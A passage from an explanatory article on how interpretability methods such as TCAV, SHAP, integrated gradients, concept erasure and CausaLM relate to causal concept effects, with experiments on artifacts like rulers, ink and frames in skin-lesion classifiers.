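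A TCAV score is the proportion of images for which the nudge raised the class score, however slightly, so a score of 1.00 is not an overestimate of an effect of 0.58. A fair test is whether the scores separate concepts that matter from concepts that don't, and here they did poorly. The bars with a 60/40 split scored 0.76 when colour had no effect, and two other sets both scored 0.96 with effects of 0.39 and 0.47. In a further set of bars, 90% of the horizontal ones and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data the network ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

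### When does a correlation become reliance?

A network does not always rely on a concept that correlates strongly with the label. With bars, a 90/10 split produced no reliance on colour and a 98/2 split produced an effect of 0.47. With scenes, even the 60/40 split produced an effect of 0.13. The strength of the correlation therefore matters, but it can't be the only factor.

A classifier may also ignore a predictive concept when the task is easy without it. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they were the two classes hardest to tell apart. When the classes were easy to separate, classifiers tended to ignore the pasted object, and its effect was zero. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly reports that models tend to learn a spurious feature when the relevant features are noisier. It adds that very large networks are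 especially prone to this because they can memorise the few training examples that lack the spurious feature. In a 99/1 split, those examples are the 1% of images that would otherwise push the network to learn the real difference.

A concept's effect also depends on the network. On the same coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues found that colour had larger effects in a deep network than in a simple one with two convolutional layers. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) offers a partial explanation. Its experiments separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and the feature's "availability", meaning whatever makes a network use the feature more than its predictive value would warrant. The bias towards available features was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and greater still in deeper ones. Predictiveness and availability can be connected, since *Shortcut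 Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a stronger spurious correlation made the shortcut easier to learn.

An auditor cannot predict the effect for a particular classifier from any of this. The correlation in the training data is a reason to run the intervention, which could show a large effect or none.

### Adjusting for other concepts

If confounding is the trouble, one could try to remove it statistically, by comparing only photographs that are alike in other respects. The standard method is backdoor adjustment, which the review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) sets out for studies that use text. For an average score and a list of confounders $Z$, it becomes

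$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=c)\right] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid C=c, Z=z\right] P(Z=z)$$

This means comparing photographs with and without rulers within each group that shares a value of $Z$, then averaging over the groups, weighted by size. This works in the ruler example if $Z$ is the diagnosis. Malignant lesions score 0.9 and benign ones 0.1, with or without a ruler, so the averages with and without rulers are both 0.50 and the estimated effect is 0.

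Choosing $Z$ is harder for real photographs, because it has to include everything that affects the score and also differs between photographs with and without the concept. Doctors may use a ruler because a mole is large or has a ragged border, or because they work at a clinic with a particular camera. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such factors for natural images. We can't use the pixels as $Z$ either, because the ruler is part of the pixels. Two photographs with identical pixels either both contain a ruler or both lack one, so comparing them can't show the ruler's effect.

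A longer list of confounders makes it harder to achieve overlap, the condition that every group includes some photographs with a ruler and some without. Twenty yes-or-no properties define more than a million groups, but ISIC 2019 has only 25,331 photographs. Statistical models can borrow information across groups, but they don't remove the difficulty. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves that a strict form of overlap limits how much the two populations can differ on average, and that the limit tightens as the number of variables grows.

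The same tension arises in text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, estimate how one attribute of a text, such as humour, affects its readers. To separate humour from the cheerfulness that often accompanies it, they need a numerical summary of the rest of the text. A crude summary leaves out things that affect readers. A detailed one may nearly give away whether the text is humorous, and that ruins the overlap. Their method weights each text by one over the estimated probability of its actual status (humorous or not), so a text with a probability of 0.01 counts a hundred times. They bound the error from the omitted information by

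$$\left|\tau_s - \tau^*\right|^2 \le \sigma^2 \, \nu^2 \, C_Y^2 \, C_D^2$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true effect and $\tau_s$ is the estimate based on the summary. The term $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting readers' responses, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. A richer summary tends to lower the first and raise the second. The last two terms describe how much the omitted information could matter, and the researcher has to choose them.

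Incomplete adjustment can still save work. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with inputs that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label isn't the one associated with that cue. If the classifier doesn't predict the associated label more often on these inputs than on controls without the cue, the method drops the cue. Only the remaining cues go through the more demanding test with edited texts. An auditor could similarly check whether the skin-lesion classifier calls more benign lesions malignant when a ruler is present. In the worked example it wouldn't, so the auditor could stop there. A positive result would be less conclusive, because doctors may measure the benign moles that look most like cancer.

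Editing avoids the need for a list, because the lesion, camera and clinic stay the same even if nobody thought to record them.

### When a confounding concept has no label

Some explanation methods estimate a concept's effect without edits, by regressing the model's output on concept labels. They need a label for every concept that matters. Suppose a model predicts stars from restaurant reviews, and that good food and good service each raise its prediction by 1 star. Reviewers report good service in 80% of the reviews with good food and 30% of those with bad food. If the labels omit service, the regression assigns food an effect of 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 1 = 1.5 stars.

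Gao and Chen (2024) analyse this bias and propose a remedy, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE). MCCE takes a language model's internal representation of the review and subtracts the part that a linear function of the labelled concepts can predict. The remainder supplies "pseudo-concepts", meant to stand in for the missing labels. A linear model then learns to predict the explained model's output from the labelled concepts and the pseudo-concepts. To estimate the effect of better food on a review, MCCE changes the food label, computes the linear model's new prediction and subtracts the explained model's actual output on the original review.

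Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB, whose reviews have labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. They hid one or two of the four concepts, in every combination, and measured the ICaCE-Error, the distance between the effect that a method predicts and the effect measured on a counterfactual pair. The comparison included a regression on the labelled concepts alone and a "causal proxy model", a second language model trained on human-edited reviews to imitate the explained model's response to edits. Lower errors are better:

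| Explained model | Concepts hidden | Regression | MCCE | Causal proxy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

MCCE had a lower error than the regression in every case, and hiding a second concept raised its error less. It roughly matched the causal proxy model and needed no edited reviews for training. But the evidence comes from a single dataset with four concepts, and Gao and Chen have not tested the method on images.

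MCCE also probably does not remove the bias it was designed to remove. In least-squares regression, adding variables orthogonal to the existing ones does not change the existing coefficients. Gao and Chen construct the pseudo-concepts to be orthogonal to the labelled concepts, so the coefficient for food in the example above would still be 1.5. The bias comes from the part of service that is correlated with food, and their construction subtracts that part.

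Pseudo-concepts probably lower the errors in another way, by supplying some of the information in the review that the prediction would otherwise miss. Both MCCE and the regression subtract the explained model's actual output from a predicted one, so anything the prediction misses adds to the error. Comparing the food coefficient with one fitted on fully labelled reviews would show whether the bias had shrunk, but Gao and Chen don't report that comparison.

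## What do attribution scores and internal interventions measure instead?

Many explanation methods avoid the work of making good counterfactual pairs. Some compute attribution scores, which divide a prediction among features or concepts, or measure its sensitivity to them. Others change values inside the network and leave the input image or text unchanged. Each method computes a different quantity, which equals the causal concept effect only in special cases, although people often read the results as "how much the concept matters".

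### A small step towards the concept

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its activations. TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced, represents a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. For rulers and a skin-lesion classifier, the procedure would be:

1. Run photographs with rulers and a set of random photographs through the network, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
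2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the rulers.
3. For each photograph of a malignant lesion, compute how fast the malignancy score changes as the activations start to move along $v$.
4. Report the share of these photographs for which the score rises.

Let $a(x)$ be the activations for input $x$, $h$ the rest of the network up to the raw score for class $k$ (before its conversion into a probability), and $X_k$ the inputs labelled $k$. Steps 3 and 4 are then

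$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

The direction $v$ may not represent rulers alone, because the linear classifier uses whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples. Suppose the layer has only two activations: $b$, which measures how ragged the lesion's border is, and $r$, a noisy ruler detector. The raw malignancy score is $2b$, so rulers don't affect it. If most of the ruler photographs show ragged lesions, the linear classifier will use both activations, and $v$ might be (0.6, 0.8). The derivative along $v$ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1.0, the highest possible, even though the CaCE of rulers is zero. Goyal and colleagues' network, whose predictions did not depend on the colour of bars, got the same TCAV score.

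Yeh and colleagues give an example of white cats and black dogs, in which the vectors for "cat" and for colour may lie close together, so TCAV could wrongly flag "cat" as relevant. Concept vectors do pick up such associations in practice. When Kim and colleagues learned a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties that CEOs wear.

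TCAV's significance test protects against meaningless vectors but not against confounding. TCAV trains the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and discards the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The confounding remains because every run uses the same ruler photographs, with the same ragged lesions. Better examples would help more, such as rulers beside harmless moles or on an empty table, and TCAV lets the user supply any examples.

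Even with a perfect ruler direction, a tiny step along it can affect the score differently from adding a whole ruler. Suppose that $r$ is 0 without a ruler and 1 with one, and that it adds $4 \times \max(0, r - 0.5)$ to the raw score. Inserting a ruler raises the score by 2, but the derivative in photographs without a ruler is zero because a tiny increase in $r$ doesn't change the score. The derivative is positive only in photographs that already have a ruler, so the TCAV score would be the share of malignant photographs that have one.

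TCAV can still identify what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a written caption, such as a cab with the word "cab" below it. They varied the noise in the pictures and captions so that some networks relied on the object and others on the caption. They estimated which one each network relied on by testing how well it did with only one of the two, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

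### Why a share is not an effect

Other methods divide a total among features or concepts using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games. Players join a team one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in the team's winnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is that credit averaged over every possible order of joining.

A feature's Shapley value doesn't determine how much the output changes when that feature is removed. The value is the feature's contribution to the output, averaged over every order in which the features can be added. Suppose a photograph contains a ruler and an ink mark, and a classifier outputs 1 if it finds either of them and 0 otherwise. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Removing the ruler from the photograph leaves the output at 1, because the ink mark is still there.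 If the classifier instead outputs 1 only when it finds both, whichever is added second raises the output, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 each, but removing the ruler lowers the output from 1 to 0.

ConceptSHAP, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applies Shapley values to a set of concepts, but the total it divides isn't a prediction. It is a completeness score $\eta$, which measures how much of the model's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

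$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores} - a_r}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - a_r}$$

Here $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and an input's concept scores measure how closely its activations align with each concept's direction. To find the best accuracy, Yeh and colleagues train a small network that turns concept scores back into activations, then let the model's remaining layers finish the prediction. If a model is right 90% of the time on two equally common classes, and 70% of the time from concept scores alone, $\eta$ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. With $m$ concepts in the set $C$, the share of concept $c_i$ is

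$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

This score measures how useful a concept is for reconstructing the model's predictions, and a concept can be useful for reconstructing them without affecting them. If ink and rulers always appeared together, each could substitute for the other in the reconstruction. Ink would then get half the total score for a classifier that responded only to rulers, although wiping off the ink would change no prediction.

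ConceptSHAP can also detect reliance that CaCE misses. Yeh and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that computes "exclusive or" on two concepts, each present in half the inputs independently of the other. The output is 1 if exactly one concept is present. Knowing one concept doesn't help predict the output, but knowing both determines it, so ConceptSHAP gives each a share of 0.5. The CaCE of each is zero because individual effects of +1 and −1 cancel out. Yeh and colleagues warn that TCAV might miss these concepts too, since it assumes a first-order relationship. The mean absolute individual effect would reveal them, since it is 1 for each concept.

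### Attribution depends on the baseline

Feature attribution methods divide a prediction among the raw inputs, such as pixels. Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often an entirely black image, and gives feature $j$ the attribution

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_j} \, d\alpha$$

The method gradually blends the baseline into the photograph, averages the output's sensitivity to the pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The attributions for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

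The baseline can hide an artifact entirely. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph equals its baseline value, so the factor $x_j - x'_j$ is zero. A black frame around a lesion therefore gets zero attribution, even if removing the frame would change the diagnosis.

Integrated gradients agrees with the causal effect if the baseline $x'$ is instead the same photograph without the ruler. By completeness, the attributions then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the individual causal concept effect of adding the ruler. But running the classifier on both photographs already gives that number, so integrated gradients adds only a map of which parts of the edit contributed.

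### Should SHAP condition or intervene?

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The calculation fixes some features at their actual values and has to fill in values for the rest. Researchers have long disagreed about where those values should come from. The conditional version draws them from inputs that share the fixed values, while the interventional version draws them from the whole dataset regardless of the fixed values.

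Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a function of two features that ignores one of them. In terms of skin photographs, suppose that half show a malignant lesion with a ruler and half show a benign lesion without one. The classifier outputs 1 for malignant lesions and 0 for benign ones, and ignores rulers. For a photograph with a malignant lesion and a ruler, the averages are:

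| Features fixed so far | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lesion | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Resulting share of the ruler** | **0.25** | **0** |
| **Resulting share of the lesion** | **0.25** | **0.5** |

The conditional version gives the ruler half the credit because learning that there is a ruler reveals that the lesion is malignant. ConExp overstates the ruler's effect for the same reason. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with interventional averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were the right quantity and that later attempts to improve the approximation were mistaken.

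They also compared interventional and conditional values numerically on linear models, including 1,000 fitted to random sets of features from smartphone motion data. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from its mean, and the interventional values came closer to it. But this definition gives zero to any feature the model doesn't use, so a defender of the conditional version could reject it.

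According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that the interventional version evaluates a model on inputs that never occur in real data, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. For images, it would combine some pixels of one photograph with the remaining pixels of another. Conditioning avoids such combinations but requires a further model of how the features are related, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. That paper also cites researchers who consider credit for indirect influence an advantage.

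*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the two versions as answers to different questions, which seems right. The interventional version tests whether a classifier uses rulers, while the conditional version measures how informative rulers are about its output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version that accounts for how features cause one another in the world. It differs from interventional SHAP much as a total effect differs from a direct effect.

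Even interventional SHAP isn't on the same scale as CaCE. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the score whenever there is a ruler, and 14% of photographs have one. The ruler's causal effect is 0.10. SHAP assigns the ruler feature 0.10 × 0.86 = 0.086 in a photograph with a ruler and −0.014 in a photograph without one. These values average to zero over the dataset, and their absolute values average to 0.024. If half the photographs had rulers, the absolute values would average 0.05, but the causal effect would still be 0.10.

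### The pixels do determine the output

Janzing and colleagues defend attribution well against the charge of confounding by distinguishing the features of the real object from the inputs to the program. Doctors' habits may link rulers to melanomas in the clinic, but for a given photograph and trained classifier, the pixels cause the output. We can therefore measure how changing the pixels affects the output without knowing how rulers get into photographs.

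This justifies causal claims about pixels. A causal claim about rulers also requires knowing which pixels belong to the ruler and what the photograph would show without it. Filling the ruler's area with grey, or with pieces of other photographs, covers the ruler with a patch but doesn't show what the photograph would look like without it. Concepts like "night time" don't correspond to a specific set of pixels.

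People also find it hard to infer concepts from maps of important pixels. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people whether a network relied on the object in a picture or on its caption, according to a 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues. With pixel maps, 52% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. With TCAV scores, almost all of them answered correctly.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

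Attribution can also fail for single features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how a model responds when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
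- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values more than $\delta$ away from it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under comparison with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

Now take any two ways the model might behave near the current value, such as ignoring the feature and responding strongly to it. For any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them, the theorem states that

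$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are the guaranteed rates of correct answers under each behaviour. Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1.

If a model has a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output, for instance 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attribution is 0.2 whether the output is flat or steep near the feature's current value, as long as the outputs at other values keep the average at 0.4. A zero attribution therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a feature, and a positive one doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the output.

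The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that the attributions for a particular trained network are wrong. It also doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and they leave open the possibility that extra knowledge about the data or the training could make the other methods reliable.

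They also show that direct testing works. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the tester wants to detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$. Running the model on $n$ random values within the range gives no false alarms and detects the response with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

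Their experiments suggest that the worst case isn't rare. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and compared attributions with the networks' actual responses. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. But each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and in the results they display it changed by no more than 10% of its range, so these tests are weak evidence about whether an attribution map would highlight an entire ruler. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

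### Erasing a concept from the representation

Concept erasure removes information about a concept from the network's activations. The auditor then runs the remaining layers and records how the output changes.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), removes a concept from a model's activations in rounds. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, takes the unit direction $w$ that the classifier uses, and replaces each activation vector $x$ with $x - (w \cdot x)w$. That classifier can no longer detect the concept, but another might, so INLP trains a new one on what remains and repeats. Each round removes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept. Many of the rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved similar protection with one well-chosen projection, and found that INLP's additional rounds had about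 the same effect as random projections.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess precisely when the average activations are the same for inputs with and without the concept. It then derives the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P W \left(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\right)$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

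Erasure reintroduces confounding because it removes everything that correlates linearly with the concept. Consider again the classifier that ignores rulers but has an average score of 0.74 for photographs with them and 0.26 for an equally large group without them. Suppose its output is a linear function of the activations. After LEACE erases "ruler", any such function must have the same average in both groups, which here is 0.50. The average falls by 0.24 for photographs with rulers and rises by 0.24 for those without. These shifts add up to the ConExp of 0.48, although the causal effect is zero.

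*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this global requirement with one that applies separately within each class of the task. In the example, scores don't vary with rulers among malignant lesions or among benign ones, so the within-class requirement would leave the scores unchanged.

Erasure can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose an activation is always 0 when there is no ruler, and is 1 or −1 equally often when there is one. Its average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a later layer could detect the ruler from its absolute value. Information can also reach the output without passing through the edited layer. The LEACE paper's "concept scrubbing" addresses this second problem by erasing the concept at every layer, but it still removes only linear information.

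The edited activations may also match no real input. If a ruler detector outputs 0 or 1 and 14% of photographs have rulers, erasing its signal sets the output to the average, 0.14, for every photograph. That value never occurred in training, so the later layers' response to it may reveal little about how they process real photographs. Erasure also estimates only the effect of removing a concept. It can't show what happens when the food in a restaurant review changes from bad to good, because an erased representation expresses neither.

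### Training a representation to forget

CausaLM tries to avoid the loss of correlated information. Feder and colleagues continue the training of BERT so that it forgets the concept under study, the "treated" concept, while remembering a control concept that might be confounded with it. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{treated}}$$

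The first term keeps BERT good at its original language tasks, and the second trains it to retain the control concept. The last term uses an adversary, a small classifier trained to predict the treated concept from BERT's representation. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT's own parameters to make the adversary's predictions worse, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on the original representation and another on the new one. For each test text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities, then average these sums across the texts.

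One experiment used 33,738 template-based sentences about people's moods. Feder and colleagues measured the true effect of gender on the mood classifier by swapping names and pronouns, for example changing Sara to Dan. They measured the effect of race by swapping names typical of European Americans and African Americans. Each concept served as the control for the other. The correlation between the concept and the mood label was almost zero in the balanced data and about 0.24 in the skewed data.

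| Concept | Training data | Measured effect | CausaLM | INLP | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender | Skewed | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race | Skewed | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimates came within 0.04 of the measured effect in every row. INLP's estimates were far too high, possibly because INLP doesn't protect the control concepts, as Feder and colleagues suggest.

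The agreement is not straightforward, because swapping the gender in a text is a different change from removing the model's information about gender. If a classifier gave a sentence 0.6 for a woman, 0.4 for a man and 0.5 without information about gender, the swap would change the score by 0.2 and the removal by only 0.1. An experiment on adjectives in film reviews is a fairer comparison, because Feder and colleagues edited the texts by deleting the adjectives. The measured effect was 0.397, and CausaLM estimated 0.385.

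CausaLM also compares two separately trained classifiers. Some of the difference between them may come from retraining, which could explain why the estimate for race in the balanced data is three times the measured effect. The second classifier can learn to rely on other clues instead of the missing concept. Choosing the control concepts also requires assumptions about which concepts are confounded with each other.

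### Setting a concept inside a bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concept scores alone, which makes it easy to intervene on a concept. In the PyTorch Concepts library, the function *torch_concepts.nn.compute_cace* sets a concept's probability to 1 for every input, then to 0, and returns the average difference in the target. The documentation calls this the "Causal Concept Effect".

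Setting a concept score in a bottleneck model skips the stage in which the model has to recognise the concept, so it doesn't measure the effect that Goyal and colleagues defined. As Yeh and colleagues explain, that definition assumes that concepts produce the input, which produces the output. In a bottleneck model, the input produces the concept scores, which produce the output.

Suppose the label score is 0.30 times the "ruler" score plus 0.40 times the "ragged border" score. Changing the "ruler" score from 0 to 1 adds 0.30 to the label score. But inserting a ruler into a photograph might raise the "ruler" score by only 0.5, because the model recognises rulers imperfectly, and lower the "ragged border" score by 0.2, because the ruler covers part of the lesion. The label score would then rise by 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07. The two effects agree if the model recognises the concept perfectly and the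 edit leaves the other scores unchanged. Even then, they describe only the bottleneck model, and if an auditor built it to imitate another classifier, the effects in that classifier may differ.

An intermediate approach changes the internal code of a separate network, then tests the explained model on a complete input. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network to encode a time series as a small number of active concepts. Changing one concept and decoding the result gives a new time series, which the explained model processes normally. This requires no access to the explained model's internals, but as with any other edit, the decoded series must differ from the original in the intended concept and little else.

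The methods differ in what they change and what they keep fixed:

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Access needed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pair | The concept in the input | The other concepts (direct effect) or the outside causes (total effect) | Model outputs | How does the output change when the concept changes? |
| TCAV | One layer's activations, by a tiny step | The input and the network | Activations and gradients | For what share of a class does a step towards the concept raise the score? |
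| ConceptSHAP | Which concept scores are available | The model's later layers | Activations and true labels | How much does the concept help to recover the model's accuracy? |
| Integrated gradients | All features, blended from a baseline | The network | Gradients | How does the difference from the baseline divide among features? |
| SHAP, interventional | Features not yet fixed, drawn from the whole dataset | Features already fixed | Model outputs | How does the difference from the average divide if we set features? |
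| SHAP, conditional | Features not yet fixed, drawn from matching inputs | Features already fixed | Model outputs and a model of the data | How does it divide if we observe features? |
| INLP, LEACE | Linear information about the concept | Other parts of the activations | Activations and concept labels | How does the output change without that information? |
| CausaLM | The representation, through further training | Control concepts, as far as training preserves them | Model weights and training data | How do predictions differ if a classifier lacks the concept? |
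| Bottleneck intervention | One concept score | The concept scores that don't depend on it | A model with named concept scores | How does the output depend on that score? |

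## What have inserted and removed artifacts shown about image classifiers?

Researchers have tested how single concepts affect image classifiers by comparing scores on pairs of images. To make the second image of each pair, they have drawn on real skin with ink, pasted frames into photographs, painted over coloured patches or generated the entire image. The method determines which effect they estimated and what else could have changed the score.

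### Ink on real skin

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet, an ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They then ran both sets of photographs through a classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images.

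The ink lowered the classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions that it labels benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the classifier catches, rose from 22 of 23 to all 23. The ink also shifted some lesions' scores more than others. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably melanomas score higher than benign lesions, fell from 0.969 to 0.922, and adding the same amount to every score would have left it unchanged.

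This is an effect on the untreated, measured with real ink rather than a digital imitation. Two photographs of the same lesion can still differ slightly in angle or light. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the lower specificity (36.7% to 55.2%) is far below 84.1%.

Winkler and colleagues also removed the markings by cropping the images around the lesion. Specificity rose to 97.2%, above the 84.1% for unmarked lesions, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink that affected the classifier's predictions, perhaps the amount of surrounding skin or the apparent size of the lesion.

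Winkler and colleagues suggest that the melanomas in the classifier's training images often had ink beside them. Their experiment can't test this, because it shows that ink changes the predictions but not how the classifier came to respond to ink.

### Frames, rulers and red circles

Pasting an artifact into existing photographs takes much less work. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) first looked for artifacts that might affect predictions by grouping skin photographs by their content and attribution maps. One of the four groups contained mostly black frames, and another often contained rulers. They then inserted three kinds of artifact into photographs of 884 lesions and recorded how the score of DenseNet121, a standard network, changed.

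The black frames all had the same size and position, while the rulers varied slightly in size, angle and position. The third artifact, a red circle at a random place, does not occur in the public skin collections. The changes are in percentage points:

| Inserted artifact | Average change, malignant lesions | Average change, benign lesions | Largest change, malignant | Largest change, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
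| Black frame | 30.77 | 32.04 | 62.43 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | 2.21 | 1.23 | 22.01 | 19.91 |
| Red circle | 2.27 | 1.50 | 15.51 | 12.78 |

Adding frames to the images raised the number of benign lesions that the network classified as malignant from 31 to 228. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report this increase of 197 as 22.29% of the 884 lesions. They also describe the 884 as a mix of benign and malignant lesions, and if so, more than 22.29% of the benign lesions switched classification.

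The red circle is a useful comparison because the network could not have learned to associate it with a diagnosis. Rulers changed the scores about as much as circles did, so this experiment gives little reason to think that the network had learned anything specific about rulers. Frames had 14 to 21 times the effect of circles. Although the average effect of rulers was small, they could still cause harm in individual cases. A ruler changed one malignant lesion's score by 22 points, and rulers changed the network's prediction for a few lesions from malignant to benign.

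A large effect doesn't prove that the network learned to associate frames with cancer, either. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) studied the natural version of such frames, the dark corners produced by the round lens of a dermatologist's magnifier. In the public collections they used, dark corners were more common in images of melanomas than in images of other lesions, so a classifier could have learned the association. But they trained one classifier from scratch on images without dark corners, then tested it on images that had them. It did worse than classifiers that had seen artificial dark corners in training, particularly at recognising lesions that were not melanomas. That classifier can't have learned a link between dark corners and melanoma, so it may have responded to the darkness itself, or to an image unlike any it had seen.

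### Removing real patches and inserting copies

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested a classifier by both inserting and removing coloured patches (calibration stickers). In the ISIC images they used, these patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

To remove a patch from a benign image, the researchers masked the patch and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible skin, a technique called inpainting. They trained this network only on images without patches so that it would learn to paint skin. They also widened the masks, because a few leftover coloured pixels could have led the network to paint the patch back in. For the opposite test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them beside malignant lesions. They discarded the images in which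 a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

Nauta and colleagues then trained a new classifier on a version of the data with every patch inpainted, and repeated both tests. Both classifiers labelled a lesion malignant if its score was above 0.4:

| Classifier | Edit | Mean absolute change in score | Share crossing the threshold | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
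| Original | Patch removed, benign | 0.268 | 21.1% | 99.9% → 78.8% |
| Original | Patch inserted, malignant | 0.462 | 69.5% | 88.6% → 19.1% |
| Retrained | Patch removed, benign | 0.044 | 0.6% | 99.9% → 99.3% |
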